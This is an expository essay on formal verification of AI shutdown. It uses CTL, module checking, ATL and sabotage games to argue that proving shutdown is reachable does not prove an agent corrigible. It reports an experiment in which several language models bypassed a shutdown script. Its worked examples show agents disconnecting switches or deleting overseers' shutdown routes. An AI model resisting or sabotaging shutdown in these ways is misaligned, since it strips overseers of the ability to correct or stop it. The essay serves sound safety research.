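# Why verified shutdown availability does not establish corrigibility

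## A shutdown path in a model, and a corrigible agent

Corrigibility is the readiness of an AI system to let people correct it, alter it or switch it off. Engineers who want a guarantee that a system will stay correctable can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system has some stated property. A verifier can prove that, in the model, some sequence of steps leads to shutdown from every state the system can reach. Because this proof only shows that the model allows those steps, it does not establish that the AI system will choose them, and corrigibility depends on what the system will choose.

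The gap is easy to miss because both claims can be stated in English as "we can always shut it down". A verifier means that a path to shutdown exists. People who rely on the claim usually take it to mean that the button will work when pressed and that the AI system won't interfere. Computer scientists distinguish these meanings with a notation that has only a few symbols to learn.

### Reading AG EF Off

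A transition system is a model made of states and the possible steps between them. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), defined it as a finite set of states, a relation that lists the permitted steps, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one step out of it, so a state in which nothing more happens gets a step back to itself. A path, or run, is an infinite sequence of states in which each follows the last by a permitted step. Where a state has several steps out, the paths fork, and together they form a tree.

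The running example is a system with four states and two parties. The agent is the AI system whose choices are in question, and the overseer is the human or humans entitled to shut it down.

| State | Who moves | Possible steps | Shortest way to Off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready | overseer | press, to Off; wait, to Working | press |
| Working | agent | work, to Ready; bypass, to Bypassed | work, press |
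| Bypassed | agent | stay, in Bypassed; reconnect, to Ready | reconnect, press |
| Off | nobody | only the loop back to Off | already there |

The system starts in Ready. The agent does a piece of work, the overseer gets a chance to press the button, and if the overseer waits, the agent does another piece. In Working, the agent can also disconnect the switch. After that, the overseer gets no turn until the agent reconnects it.

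An agent's policy is the rule that determines its choice in each situation. It selects only some of the steps in the table, so agents with the same table can behave differently. One might always work, while another might bypass at the first opportunity.

To state properties of such systems, Clarke and Emerson devised computation tree logic, or CTL. Its temporal formulas pair a letter for paths with a letter for moments. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here". G means "at every state along the path" and F means "at some state along the path, now or later". The formula AG EF Off then reads, from left to right: on all paths (A), at every state along them (G), there is some path (E) on which, now or later (F), the system is in Off. Writing s₀ for the initial state and →* for "can reach in zero or more steps", it comes to

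s₀ satisfies AG EF Off if and only if, for every state s, s₀ →* s implies s →* Off.

We call this property availability. Engineers have long wanted it for ordinary machines. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) uses the same formula, with "reset" in place of Off, to require that a device can return to its reset state from anywhere. The path quantifier E ranges over everyone's steps without distinguishing who takes them. For example, the path from Bypassed to Off begins with a step by the agent and ends with one by the overseer.

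### How a model checker decides it

A model checker is a program that automatically checks whether a transition system satisfies a formula. To evaluate EF Off, Clarke and colleagues' algorithm searches backwards. It starts with the set of states that are already Off, repeatedly adds every state with a step into the set, and stops when a round adds nothing. The result is the set of states that can reach Off. To check AG EF Off, the program then tests whether every state reachable from the initial state is in that set.

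In the example, the collection starts as {Off}. Ready has a step into Off (press), so the first round adds Ready. Working and Bypassed both have steps into Ready (work and reconnect), so the second round adds them. The collection now contains all four states, and therefore every reachable state, so AG EF Off holds.

Suppose the designers had left out reconnect. The backward search would collect Off, Ready and Working, then stop without reaching Bypassed. Because the system could still enter Bypassed, the formula would be false. Clarke and colleagues' program also looks for a path that demonstrates such a failure, in this case wait followed by bypass. Designers can thus discover before building the system that it could enter a state with no path to Off. A proof of AG EF Off establishes that the model has no such reachable state.

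The check is also fast. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and steps, and in 1986 the program handled several hundred states in seconds. The main difficulty is the size of the model, because the number of states grows with the product of the sizes of the components.

AF Off is a much stronger claim than availability. It means that every path eventually reaches Off; Clarke and colleagues gloss AF as "inevitable" and EF as "potentially holds". In the four-state system, AF Off is false in every state except Off. An overseer who is happy with the agent's work may wait at every turn, and the system then alternates between Ready and Working forever. No designer would want to forbid that run, since an agent that shuts down whatever happens is of little use. The two formulas are easy to confuse, even in the specialist literature.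 Konur (2010), in *A Survey on Temporal Logics*, lists the availability formula, with p for Off, and explains it as "At all paths p holds after some time", which is closer to AF.

When Clarke and colleagues checked a network protocol with 251 states, they found that message delivery was possible but not inevitable. Their requirement that every message sent must arrive was false, because the model contains infinite runs on which the channel loses or garbles the message every time the sender repeats it. The requirement held when they checked only "fair" runs, meaning those that return to the initial state infinitely often. The engineers had to add this assumption about the channel themselves, because the list of permitted steps does not contain it. One could similarly try to get from available shutdown to actual shutdown by assuming that an agent that can reconnect the switch eventually will.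 This sort of assumption is reasonable for a noisy channel, but for an agent it presupposes most of what the proof was meant to show.

### Why no property of single runs expresses it

Many verification tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single run. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. LTL cannot express availability. Gordon proves this with a two-state example on a lecture slide in *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*.

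Let M be a system with states s₀ and s₁. From s₀ it can stay in s₀ or move to s₁, and from s₁ it can only stay in s₁. Some fact P is true in s₁ and false in s₀, so M can always reach a state where P holds. Let M′ be M without s₁ and the steps that involve it. The only run of M′ stays in s₀ forever and never reaches P. That run is also a run of M, so any formula about single runs that is true of all runs of M is also true of all runs of M′. But "can always reach P" holds in M and fails in M′, so no formula about single runs expresses it.

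Gordon uses his deletion to make a point about the expressive power of a logic, but an agent's policy can remove steps in the same way. If P is Off and an agent chooses the step at s₀, then M is the model the verifier checked, and M′ is what remains once the agent always chooses the loop. A property that holds on every run carries over to every policy, provided the model lists every step the agent could take, because a policy can only remove runs. If the verifier had proved AF Off, no choice by the agent could undo it. Availability, however, depends on certain steps, which a policy can remove. In the four-state system, a policy that never chooses reconnect removes that step just as a designer would by forgetting to include it, but the checker works on the full table, so it detects only the designer's omission.

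*Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) illustrates the same point from an observer's perspective, using a textbook example of two vending machines. Both accept a coin and deliver either soda or beer. In the first machine, both drinks are still possible after the coin goes in, and the machine selects one. The second has a button for each drink and blocks one of the buttons as soon as it receives the coin. Both machines have the same runs, in which payments and drinks alternate. No property of single runs can distinguish the machines, because they differ only in which drinks are still possible after the coin goes in.

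An inspector who has only an AI system's logs is in the same position. The inspector can tell from the logs that the system shut down on some occasion, but needs the model to establish that a path to shutdown was open on the others. The proof of availability and observation of the agent therefore each provide information that the other doesn't. The textbook adds that the customer can't control which drink comes out of either machine, even though both drinks are possible in the first.

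### What corrigibility asks of the agent

The standard definition comes from a short workshop paper. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from agents that maximise the expected value of some utility function U, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Almost whatever U measures, such an agent will get more of it by continuing to run, and it will also get more of it if nobody replaces U with something else. By default, then, it has an incentive to resist shutdown and modification, and this remains so even if it knows that its overseer meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues wanted agents without that incentive. In their usage a corrigible agent puts up with correction from outside, or helps with it, in many forms, and their definition sets four conditions as the minimum:

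1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the overseer's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the overseer.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to tell the overseer about the breakage.
4. It preserves the overseer's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. It creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

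All four clauses are about conduct, and the four-state system shows how this differs from availability. Reconnect is a possible step in Bypassed, but clause 3 requires a tendency to take it. Clause 2 has no counterpart in the model, because press and wait are bare steps with no record of what the overseer believes or how the overseer came to believe it. The model also has no state in which the agent has built a second agent, so clause 4 can be applied only to the one switch.

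Soares and colleagues also wanted more than good behavior. They wanted a system that never has an incentive to deceive its overseers or block the button. They thought that adding explicit penalties for these actions to an ordinary utility function was a poor approach, because the original incentive would remain and the agent would have reason to look for ways of influencing its overseer that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. On this view, even a full description of the agent's policy in the four-state system may not be enough to determine whether the agent is corrigible. Two agents may both choose work on every turn, one because it has no reason to bypass the switch and the other because it would currently lose more than it gained by doing so.

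Soares and colleagues used a single shutdown button as a test case and asked what utility function would make an agent behave correctly around it. U_N is the overseer's first, possibly flawed, attempt to specify the agent's ordinary goal, and U is the function the agent would maximise. They set five requirements on U: (1) it must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the overseer presses the button; (2) it must give no incentive to prevent the press; (3) it must give no incentive to cause the press, since an agent that is keen on shutdown might do harm to provoke it; (4) it must favour building subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands; and (5) it must otherwise lead the agent to maximise U_N. Without the fifth requirement the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing meets the other four. Soares and colleagues knew of no function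 that met all five, and their theorems concern how plausible candidates fail.

Later authors have mostly worked on a narrower property than corrigibility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to. He gives two conditions that are together sufficient for this: the shutdown button is always operational and within the overseer's control, and the agent always shuts down when someone presses it. His shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when the overseer presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He notes that corrigibility also requires an agent to repair the button, accept changes to its architecture, and keep all these behaviors through self-modification and the creation of subagents.

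Separating the two conditions helps in interpreting verification results. In the four-state system, every press leads straight to Off, and a model checker would confirm this. But the agent can still violate the other condition by bringing about a state in which no press occurs.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) narrows the demand again. His agents must shut down on request in specified circumstances C, must not try to prevent such requests in C, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. These requests need not come through a button. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since he does not assume that an agent would be at fault for encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In his argument about existential risk, C covers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, so an agent could ignore shutdown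 requests during routine work and still meet the requirements.

| Demand on the agent | Four-part definition of corrigibility | Five requirements on U | Thornley's shutdown problem | Thorstad's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuts down when asked | yes | yes | yes | in circumstances C |
| Does not prevent the request | yes | yes | yes | in circumstances C |
| Does not cause the request | only where this involves manipulation or deceit | yes | yes | no |
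| Repairs or reports broken safety measures | yes | no | no | no |
| Makes sure that successors obey too | yes | yes | no | no |
| Otherwise pursues its goals well | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Neither claim implies the other

Suppose first that an agent is fully willing to be shut down, and that the four-state system has a fifth state, Broken, which it enters from Working when a relay burns out. In Broken no press is possible. The agent has no tools and cannot halt itself, so it can only report the fault and remain where it is. AG EF Off is now false, because the system can reach Broken and cannot get from there to Off. Yet the agent never touches the switch, deceives nobody and reports the fault at once, as clause 3 requires of an agent that cannot make the repair.

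Clause 4 requires the agent to preserve the overseer's ability to shut it down. It seems better to read this as a demand on what the agent does with the options it has. If the agent had to succeed in keeping that ability intact whatever happens, the clause would rule this case out, but a burnt-out relay could then make an agent incorrigible without any change in the agent. If the overseer responds by fitting a second power switch, the new path from Broken to Off makes the formula true again, also without changing the agent.

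In the other direction, an agent in the original system might choose bypass whenever it can. The table is unchanged, so AG EF Off still holds in the model, but the agent violates clauses 1 and 4 at its first opportunity.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which something close to this happened. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, and the models used a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models received notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A shutdown path was therefore available, and a model only had to request the next problem to take it. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still bypassed the script and continued to later problems in 88% to 95% of cases. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for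 Grok 4.

Thorstad does not think this is much evidence of a general tendency to resist, since it is one study of one task, and a team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour completely in three leading models. He may well be right, but the example does not depend on such a tendency. Whether the models were confused or persisting with their task, changing the wording of the prompt took GPT-5 from nearly always avoiding shutdown to never avoiding it. The command and the script were there in both conditions, so a proof that shutdown was reachable would have been the same for both.

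A stricter designer might remove the bypass option, leaving only Ready, Working and Off. The overseer then has a working switch at the end of every piece of work, whatever policy the agent follows. This makes the system safer, and it is roughly why nobody worries about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Thornley counts MuZero as shutdownable because, as far as anyone can tell, it does not know that humans could shut it down and could not stop them even if it knew. But MuZero is not corrigible in the 2015 sense either, because a program that does not know about its off switch has no tendency to repair the switch or report that it is broken.

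The missing disposition is harmless in MuZero. It would matter more in an agent that understood its situation and lacked only the means to act on it, and Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". ("Wants" need not imply an inner life; Thornley, for example, uses it to mean acting as though the agent wanted something.) They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They worried that a sufficiently capable agent might find ways around restrictions that had looked solid to the people who designed them. Such a step is not in the three-state model, so the model would no longer describe the machine, even though the proof about the model would still be valid.

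## Shutdown that is possible and shutdown that the overseer can force

In the four-state system, every path from Bypassed to Off requires the agent to reconnect the switch, so the proof of availability relies on the agent's cooperation. If the overseer wants to shut the agent down because it has stopped cooperating, the agent is unlikely to reconnect the switch.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking*, illustrated the same problem with two drinks machines. Both boil water and then serve tea or coffee, but the automatic machine picks the drink itself, while the customer-operated machine lets the customer pick. It is always possible for the automatic machine to serve tea eventually, but not for the customer-operated one, because every customer in an endless queue might ask for coffee. Both machines have the same tree of possible runs, so AG EF tea holds for both under ordinary model checking.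 Kupferman and Vardi call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour also depends on its environment's choices. Ordinary model checking treats every system as closed.

### What one policy does to the formula

Under the policy "bypass, then stay", Ready keeps both of its steps, since they belong to the overseer. Working keeps only bypass, and Bypassed keeps only stay. The backward search on this smaller system starts with Off and adds Ready, which has the press step. No state has a step into Ready, because the policy removes both work and reconnect, so the search stops at {Off, Ready}. The system can still reach Working and Bypassed, so AG EF Off is false in the restricted model, although it is true in the full model.

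The opposite can also happen. Suppose the designers leave reconnect out of the table, so that AG EF Off fails, and the agent's policy is always to work. The system then never enters Bypassed, and the formula holds for the restricted model. So the result for the full table doesn't determine whether shutdown stays reachable once the agent follows its policy. Designers who knew the policy could check the restricted model, but they usually don't know a trained agent's policy in a form they could check.

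### The fairness reply

A defender of the availability proof might argue that a system that can reconnect on every turn will surely do so eventually, rather than stay in Bypassed forever. A theorem supports this intuition when every step in the table has a fixed positive probability and Off is final. The system is then a finite Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance, and AG EF Off holds if and only if the system reaches Off with probability 1.

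If AG EF Off holds, every reachable state has a path to Off of at most n steps, where n is the number of states. If the least likely step has probability p, the system has a chance of at least pⁿ of reaching Off within the next n steps from any reachable state. The chance that it has not reached Off after k such stretches is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the system eventually shuts down with probability 1. Conversely, if AG EF Off fails, the system has a positive probability of entering a state with no path to Off, so the probability of shutdown is below 1.

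If both parties in the four-state system choose by tossing a fair coin, then from any state the system has at least a one-in-four chance of shutting down within two steps. After twenty steps, the probability that it is still running is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

Verification researchers often make this kind of assumption without mentioning probabilities. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) classifies the versions in the literature. Weak fairness requires a step that is continuously available from some point on to occur infinitely often. This excludes the run that stays in Bypassed forever, since reconnect is available throughout. It doesn't exclude the run that alternates between Ready and Working, because press is available in only one of those two states. Strong fairness requires any step that becomes available infinitely often to occur infinitely often,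 which excludes that run too. If we impose strong fairness on every step, all runs of the four-state system end in Off. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that on finite systems this is as strong as any fairness assumption can be, and essentially the same as the probabilistic version.

But the assumption covers the overseer's steps as well as the agent's. It implies that even an overseer who is entirely happy with the agent will eventually press the button, which suggests that the assumption is too strong for a system whose parties make deliberate choices.

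The reconnect step is the more serious problem. An agent with the default incentive that Soares and colleagues described has a reason to avoid this step, and assuming fairness means assuming that it will sometimes take the step anyway. Van Glabbeek and Höfner state that a liveness proof (a proof that something good eventually happens) under fairness gives only a conditional guarantee about a finished system. If the system doesn't behave fairly, "all bets are off". They also describe using fairness as part of a specification that implementers must satisfy. Designers could use it this way and require that any agent they build eventually reconnects a disconnected switch. This requirement seems sensible, but it is part of corrigibility, and someone would still have to show that the agent meets it.

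Randomness in an agent's choices meets the theorem's condition only if it gives the agent a positive probability of reconnecting. Suppose that the agent reconnects with probability one in a million on each turn in Bypassed. The theorem applies, and if the overseer also presses with some fixed positive probability, shutdown has probability 1. But the agent will spend a million turns in Bypassed on average each time it goes there. If the probability of reconnecting is exactly zero, the guarantee disappears. The formula depends only on whether this probability is zero, but the overseer also cares a great deal about how large it is.

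The probabilities also have to stay fixed. Imagine an agent that reconnects with probability 1/4 on its first turn in Bypassed, 1/9 on its second, 1/16 on its third, and so on. Reconnecting has a positive probability on every turn, but the probability that the agent never does it is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its behaviour depends on how long it has been in Bypassed as well as on the state.

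Engineers can make weaker assumptions about almost any system. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) gives progress as the minimum, meaning that a system eventually takes a step if it can do so without waiting for its surroundings. Justness extends this to the separate components of a system, so that a busy component can't keep an unrelated one from ever acting. Neither assumption helps in Bypassed, because staying counts as one of the agent's own steps, so an agent that stays forever satisfies both.

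### Module checking

Kupferman and Vardi solve this by checking the formula against everything the environment might do. They divide the states of a transition system into system states and environment states, and call the result a module. Unwinding the module from its initial state gives the infinite tree of all its runs. At each node where the environment moves, we may prune branches as long as at least one remains, because the environment can't block the system completely. Nodes where the system moves keep all their branches. The module satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every tree this pruning can produce.

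In the usual application, the environment is the unpredictable world around an engineered machine. For shutdown, we can instead treat the agent as the environment, since its choices are the ones in doubt. Working and Bypassed become environment states, while Ready and Off are system states. Each pruned tree then represents a way the agent might behave. Pruning can differ between visits to the same state, so the trees include behaviours that depend on memory, as *Enriched μ-Calculi Module Checking* (Ferrante, Murano and Parente, 2008) points out. In one tree, for example, the agent might reconnect after its first bypass and never again. Some trees keep several branches at a node, which leaves open what the agent does there.

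The four-state system fails this test for AG EF Off, because cutting the reconnect branch at every Bypassed node leaves no path from those nodes to Off. The trees to check include the original, uncut tree, so any system that passes module checking also passes ordinary model checking. The example shows that the converse is false.

Kupferman and Vardi prove that the two tests always give the same result for formulas whose only quantifier is A, because pruning can only remove runs. Module checking can give a different result when a formula contains E, as the availability formula does.

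A failed module check shows only that at least one possible behaviour of the environment violates the formula. The actual agent may never behave that way. In the four-state system, the failure is equally compatible with an agent that always works and one that always bypasses.

### Giving the overseer a strategy

Formulas in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can specify who is able to bring about an outcome. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, replaces the path quantifiers of CTL with an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of players, not the quantifier A for "all paths". A player's strategy is a rule that picks one of the player's available moves, given the history so far. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F Off is true in a state if the players in A have strategies such that, when they follow them, every run from that state reaches Off, whatever the other players do.

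The CTL quantifiers are the two extreme cases. If all players are in A, they can jointly pick any path, so ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ means the same as E. If nobody is in A, the formula has to hold on every path, so ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩ means the same as the path quantifier A. In the four-state system, EF Off is therefore ⟨⟨overseer, agent⟩⟩F Off, which makes it explicit that the agent is on the overseer's team.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gigamax, a system in which several processors share memory. Its designers wanted to rule out any state in which a processor is permanently blocked from a memory cell, and they expressed this requirement in CTL. The formula established only that a processor could eventually read and write if all the processors cooperated, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". With the strategic operator, the requirement is that the processor gets access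 no matter what the others do, which they call "adversarial possibility".

A program can find the states where ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off is true by reusing the backward search with one change. If the overseer moves in a state, the search still adds that state when at least one step from it leads into the set. If the agent moves, the search adds the state only when every step from it leads into the set. In the four-state system, the search starts with Off and adds Ready, because the overseer can press. It can't add Working, because the agent can go from there to Bypassed, and it can't add Bypassed, because the agent can stay there.

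| State | EF Off | ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready | true | true | the overseer presses |
| Working | true | false | the agent can bypass, then stay |
| Bypassed | true | false | the agent can stay |
| Off | true | true | already there |

Enforceability requires ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off to be true in every reachable state, written AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off. The four-state system doesn't meet this requirement. The table also shows why the AG matters. ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off is true in Ready, where the system starts, so checking only that state would miss the problem. An overseer who presses on the first turn is certain to succeed but gets no work out of the agent. If the overseer waits even once, the system moves to Working, where shutdown is no longer guaranteed.

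### Why the two tests agree

Module checking of AG EF Off requires that, for every way the agent might behave, each reachable state has some path to Off. The overseer's steps on that path can depend on the agent's behaviour. ATL expresses enforceability, which requires a single overseer strategy that works against every agent. This condition is generally harder to meet.

The two conditions coincide for shutdown in a turn-based system, where both players always know the current state. Let W be the set of states that the modified backward search collects.

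Suppose first that every reachable state is in W, so the search added each one in some round. At each state where the overseer moves, at least one step leads to a state from an earlier round, and pruning can't remove the overseer's steps. At each state where the agent moves, all steps lead to states from earlier rounds, and pruning leaves at least one of them. Following these steps always leads to Off, so the module check succeeds. The overseer also has a winning strategy: always move to a state from an earlier round.

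Suppose that some reachable state is outside W. If it belongs to the overseer, every step from it stays outside W, since otherwise the search would have added it. If it belongs to the agent, at least one step stays outside. An agent that always takes such a step keeps the system out of Off forever, whatever the overseer does. The module check therefore fails under the pruning that keeps all branches on the way to that state and, from there on, removes every agent step that leads into W.

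So from each state, either the overseer can force shutdown or the agent can prevent it. Game theorists call such a game determined. Kupferman and Vardi's algorithm for checking AG EF formulas on modules uses the same modified search for this reason.

The agreement doesn't extend to all formulas. Researchers long took CTL module checking to be a special case of ATL, until a 2014 proof refuted this (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2020, *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems*). In module checking, the environment's pruning applies throughout a nested formula and may leave several branches open. In ATL, each strategic operator starts a new game in which a strategy picks one move at a time.

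### Chance and hidden states

A module has only two kinds of state, so a designer who wants to include chance has to assign it to one of them. Suppose that after a bypass the agent can't reconnect the switch itself, but the loose wire may fall back into place. If the designer makes Bypassed a system state, the search adds it to the set as long as one step from it leads into the set. The step to Ready does, so the search adds Bypassed and then Working, and the check succeeds by treating the wire's fall as something the overseer can rely on.

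Treating chance as the overseer's ally is less worrying than treating the agent as one, since a loose wire doesn't act to prevent shutdown. If the wire has a fixed, positive probability of falling back into place, the Markov chain argument applies. An overseer who presses at every opportunity will then reach Off with probability 1, though it could take a very long time. Designers who need shutdown within a day should assign chance to the environment instead. In ATL, they can make chance a third player, so that ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off holds only if the overseer can force shutdown without relying on luck, as ⟨⟨overseer, chance⟩⟩F Off does.

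What the overseer can see matters as well. Imagine a panel with two buttons, only one of which is live. The agent picks the live button out of the overseer's sight, and after each press of the dead one it picks again. For every choice the agent makes, some press leads straight to Off, so the module check succeeds, and so does the ATL check with full information. But an overseer who can't see the wiring has no plan that is certain to work, because for any fixed sequence of presses there is an agent that always wires up the other button. (Tossing a coin each time would succeed eventually with probability 1, if the agent can't predict the coin.)

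ATL has versions for players with partial information, in which a strategy must pick the same move in situations that the player can't tell apart. These versions are much harder to check. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) report in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* that checking is in general undecidable for groups of players who remember what they have seen, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. For a single player with memory, checking takes exponential time. This matters for shutdown because the overseer may be a team whose members see different parts of the system.

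Partial information also affects what a failed check means. The usual semantics allows the opposing players to use full information and perfect memory, even if the real ones have neither. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, object that this makes a failed check inconclusive, because the check may overestimate the opponents. For example, an agent that can't detect whether its switch is connected might be unable to carry out the strategy that defeats the overseer in the model.

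### What the stronger check costs

With full information, verifying enforceability takes little more computation than verifying availability. The table gives the known complexity results for finite systems, compiled by Bozzelli and colleagues, and the running times for the shutdown property from Kupferman and Vardi and from Alur and colleagues.

| Method | Any formula | One fixed formula, growing model | The shutdown property |
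| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTL model checking | polynomial time | logarithmic memory (NLOGSPACE) | linear time |
| CTL module checking | exponential time | polynomial time | linear time |
| ATL model checking | polynomial time | polynomial time | linear time |

Module checking takes a lot of computation in general because the environment can prune in infinitely many ways, and a complicated formula may require the checker to track many of them at once. AG EF Off avoids this computation because the modified search is enough to check it. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) conclude in *Module checking* that for such "always possibly" properties, existing tools either work correctly on open systems or need only an easy adjustment.

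The remaining difference is in memory. Ordinary model checking of a fixed formula needs very little memory relative to the size of the model. Kupferman and Vardi explain that this matters when the model is a product of many components, because the memory needed grows with the size of the components, even though the product is exponentially larger. They prove that module checking of AG EF formulas is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists don't expect such problems to allow the same saving. This could be a practical obstacle for a large system, but it is hardly a reason to check only availability in a small one.

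### The system without the bypass step

The simplest repair is to remove the bypass step from the three-state system. The modified search starts with Off and adds Ready, because the overseer can press. It then adds Working, because the agent's only step from there leads to Ready. All three states are now in the set, so AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off is true.

This establishes that, in every state the system can reach, the overseer can force shutdown within two steps by pressing at the next opportunity, whichever of the listed steps the agent takes. Unlike the availability guarantee, this one still holds when we restrict the model to any particular policy, because it already covers every agent. It doesn't imply AF Off, since the overseer may choose to wait forever. It also depends on the overseer pressing when shutdown is needed and on the table remaining accurate while the system runs.

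The table also assumes that the agent's turn ends. In the three-state model, the agent can't remain in Working, because the only step from there leads to Ready. If a real agent can prolong its work indefinitely, the model should include a step from Working back to itself. The search could then no longer add Working, and enforceability would fail even though the agent never touches the switch. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note that CTL has progress built in, because it considers only infinite paths, so a CTL check covers the possibility that work never finishes only if the designers put it into the model.

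Adding an interrupt would restore enforceability. Alur and colleagues' models allow several players to move at once, so we can let the overseer choose between press and wait during Working while the agent chooses whether to continue. We then make a press lead to Off whatever the agent chooses at that moment.

A different repair makes shutdown enforceable without making the agent corrigible. Suppose the designers keep the bypass step but add a timer that reconnects the switch after one turn, so that the only step out of Bypassed leads to Ready. The search now collects all four states, and enforceability holds. But the agent could still disconnect its switch every time it finished waiting for the overseer, violating the first and fourth clauses of the definition of corrigibility each time, and the overseer would still be able to shut it down a few steps later.

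## Agents that change which actions and states are possible

The checks for availability and enforceability both use the same fixed table of steps. If the agent can alter the real system in ways the table leaves out, a proof about the table no longer shows whether the overseer can shut the agent down. Switching from availability to enforceability, the stronger check, doesn't fix this.

Model checkers normally treat the structure of a running system as fixed. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, argue that many real systems change during operation, such as when security staff remove vulnerable parts of a network. An AI agent that administers computers makes such changes as part of its ordinary work. It might delete an account, close a network port or rewrite a configuration file, and any of these could remove a step from the overseer's route to shutdown, even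 if the agent has no tendency to resist.

### Sabotage games

Logicians study this kind of change with sabotage games. A runner moves along the links of a graph towards a target, while an opponent, usually called the demon, permanently deletes links. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) compares the runner to a passenger who wants to get from Amsterdam to Copenhagen while the railway cancels connections. For shutdown, the overseer is the runner, Off is the target, and the agent is the demon. The demon can delete a link anywhere in the graph, while the runner can use only the links from its current node.

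Gierasimczuk and Thoft prove that if there is at most one link from any node to another, the runner can win only if it starts at the target or one step away. From any other start, the demon can delete any links it likes until the runner is one step from the target, then delete the only link from the runner's node to the target. Any shutdown procedure with two or more stages therefore needs some redundancy to survive such an opponent.

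### A shutdown procedure with four links

Suppose the overseer has to get authorisation before cutting the power. The graph has three nodes: Ready, Authorised and Off. Two links lead from Ready to Authorised, one for each colleague who can authorise a shutdown, and two lead from Authorised to Off, one for each power switch. In each round the overseer moves along a link or waits, and then the agent deletes one link.

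The undamaged graph satisfies AG EF Off. It also satisfies AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off, since the overseer needs only two moves and the agent has none.

An overseer who starts at once still wins when the agent can delete links. The overseer moves to Authorised, the agent deletes one link, and at least one of the two links to Off remains for the overseer's next move.

An overseer who waits one round loses if the agent uses that round to delete one of the two links from Authorised to Off. Whether the overseer then moves to Authorised or waits again, the agent deletes the other link. If the agent had first deleted a link from Ready to Authorised instead, the overseer could still win, because the overseer needs only one link out of Ready.

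More generally, an overseer who wants to be able to wait w rounds needs at least w + 1 links from Ready to Authorised and w + 2 from Authorised to Off. Overseers usually want to let an agent work for a long time and shut it down only if something goes wrong, so no fixed number of spare links is enough against an agent that deletes one every round.

The result also depends on the rules. *Losing Connection* (Li, 2018) describes the game with the demon moving first in each round. Under that rule the overseer loses even by starting at once, since letting the agent go first is the same as waiting one round. Li also considers a local version, in which the demon can delete only links that leave the runner's current node. The agent then couldn't tamper with the power switches in advance, so the overseer could wait one round in Ready, though not two.

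In another of Li's versions, the demon picks a property and deletes every link from the runner's node to nodes with that property. Both power switches lead to Off, so the agent can remove them together, and the overseer loses however quickly it acts. An agent could also disable real switches together if they depend on the same account or software. Extra switches help only to the extent that the agent has to disable them separately.

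### Putting the deletions into a fixed model

A designer who knows which links the agent can delete doesn't need a new kind of model. It is enough to make the states larger, so that each records the overseer's position and the links that remain. A deletion is then an ordinary step from one state to another. Gierasimczuk and Thoft build their models this way, and can then write "the runner can win" as ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩F target, just as for any other game in ATL. (They use ATL\*, an extension that allows more complicated goals, such as visiting the target infinitely often.)

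The example has three positions and 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of remaining links, so it needs at most 3 × 16 = 48 states at the start of a round. Also recording whose turn it is at most doubles that number. The table covers the sixteen states in which the overseer is in Ready and about to move.

| Links left from Ready to Authorised | Links left from Authorised to Off | States | EF Off | ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off |
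| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 | true | true |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 6 | true | false |
| none left at one stage or both | | 7 | false | false |

In the middle row, Off is reachable only because the agent might use its turn on a link that no longer matters. If the overseer keeps waiting, the system can reach the states in the last row, so AG EF Off is false in the larger model, although it was true of the undamaged graph.

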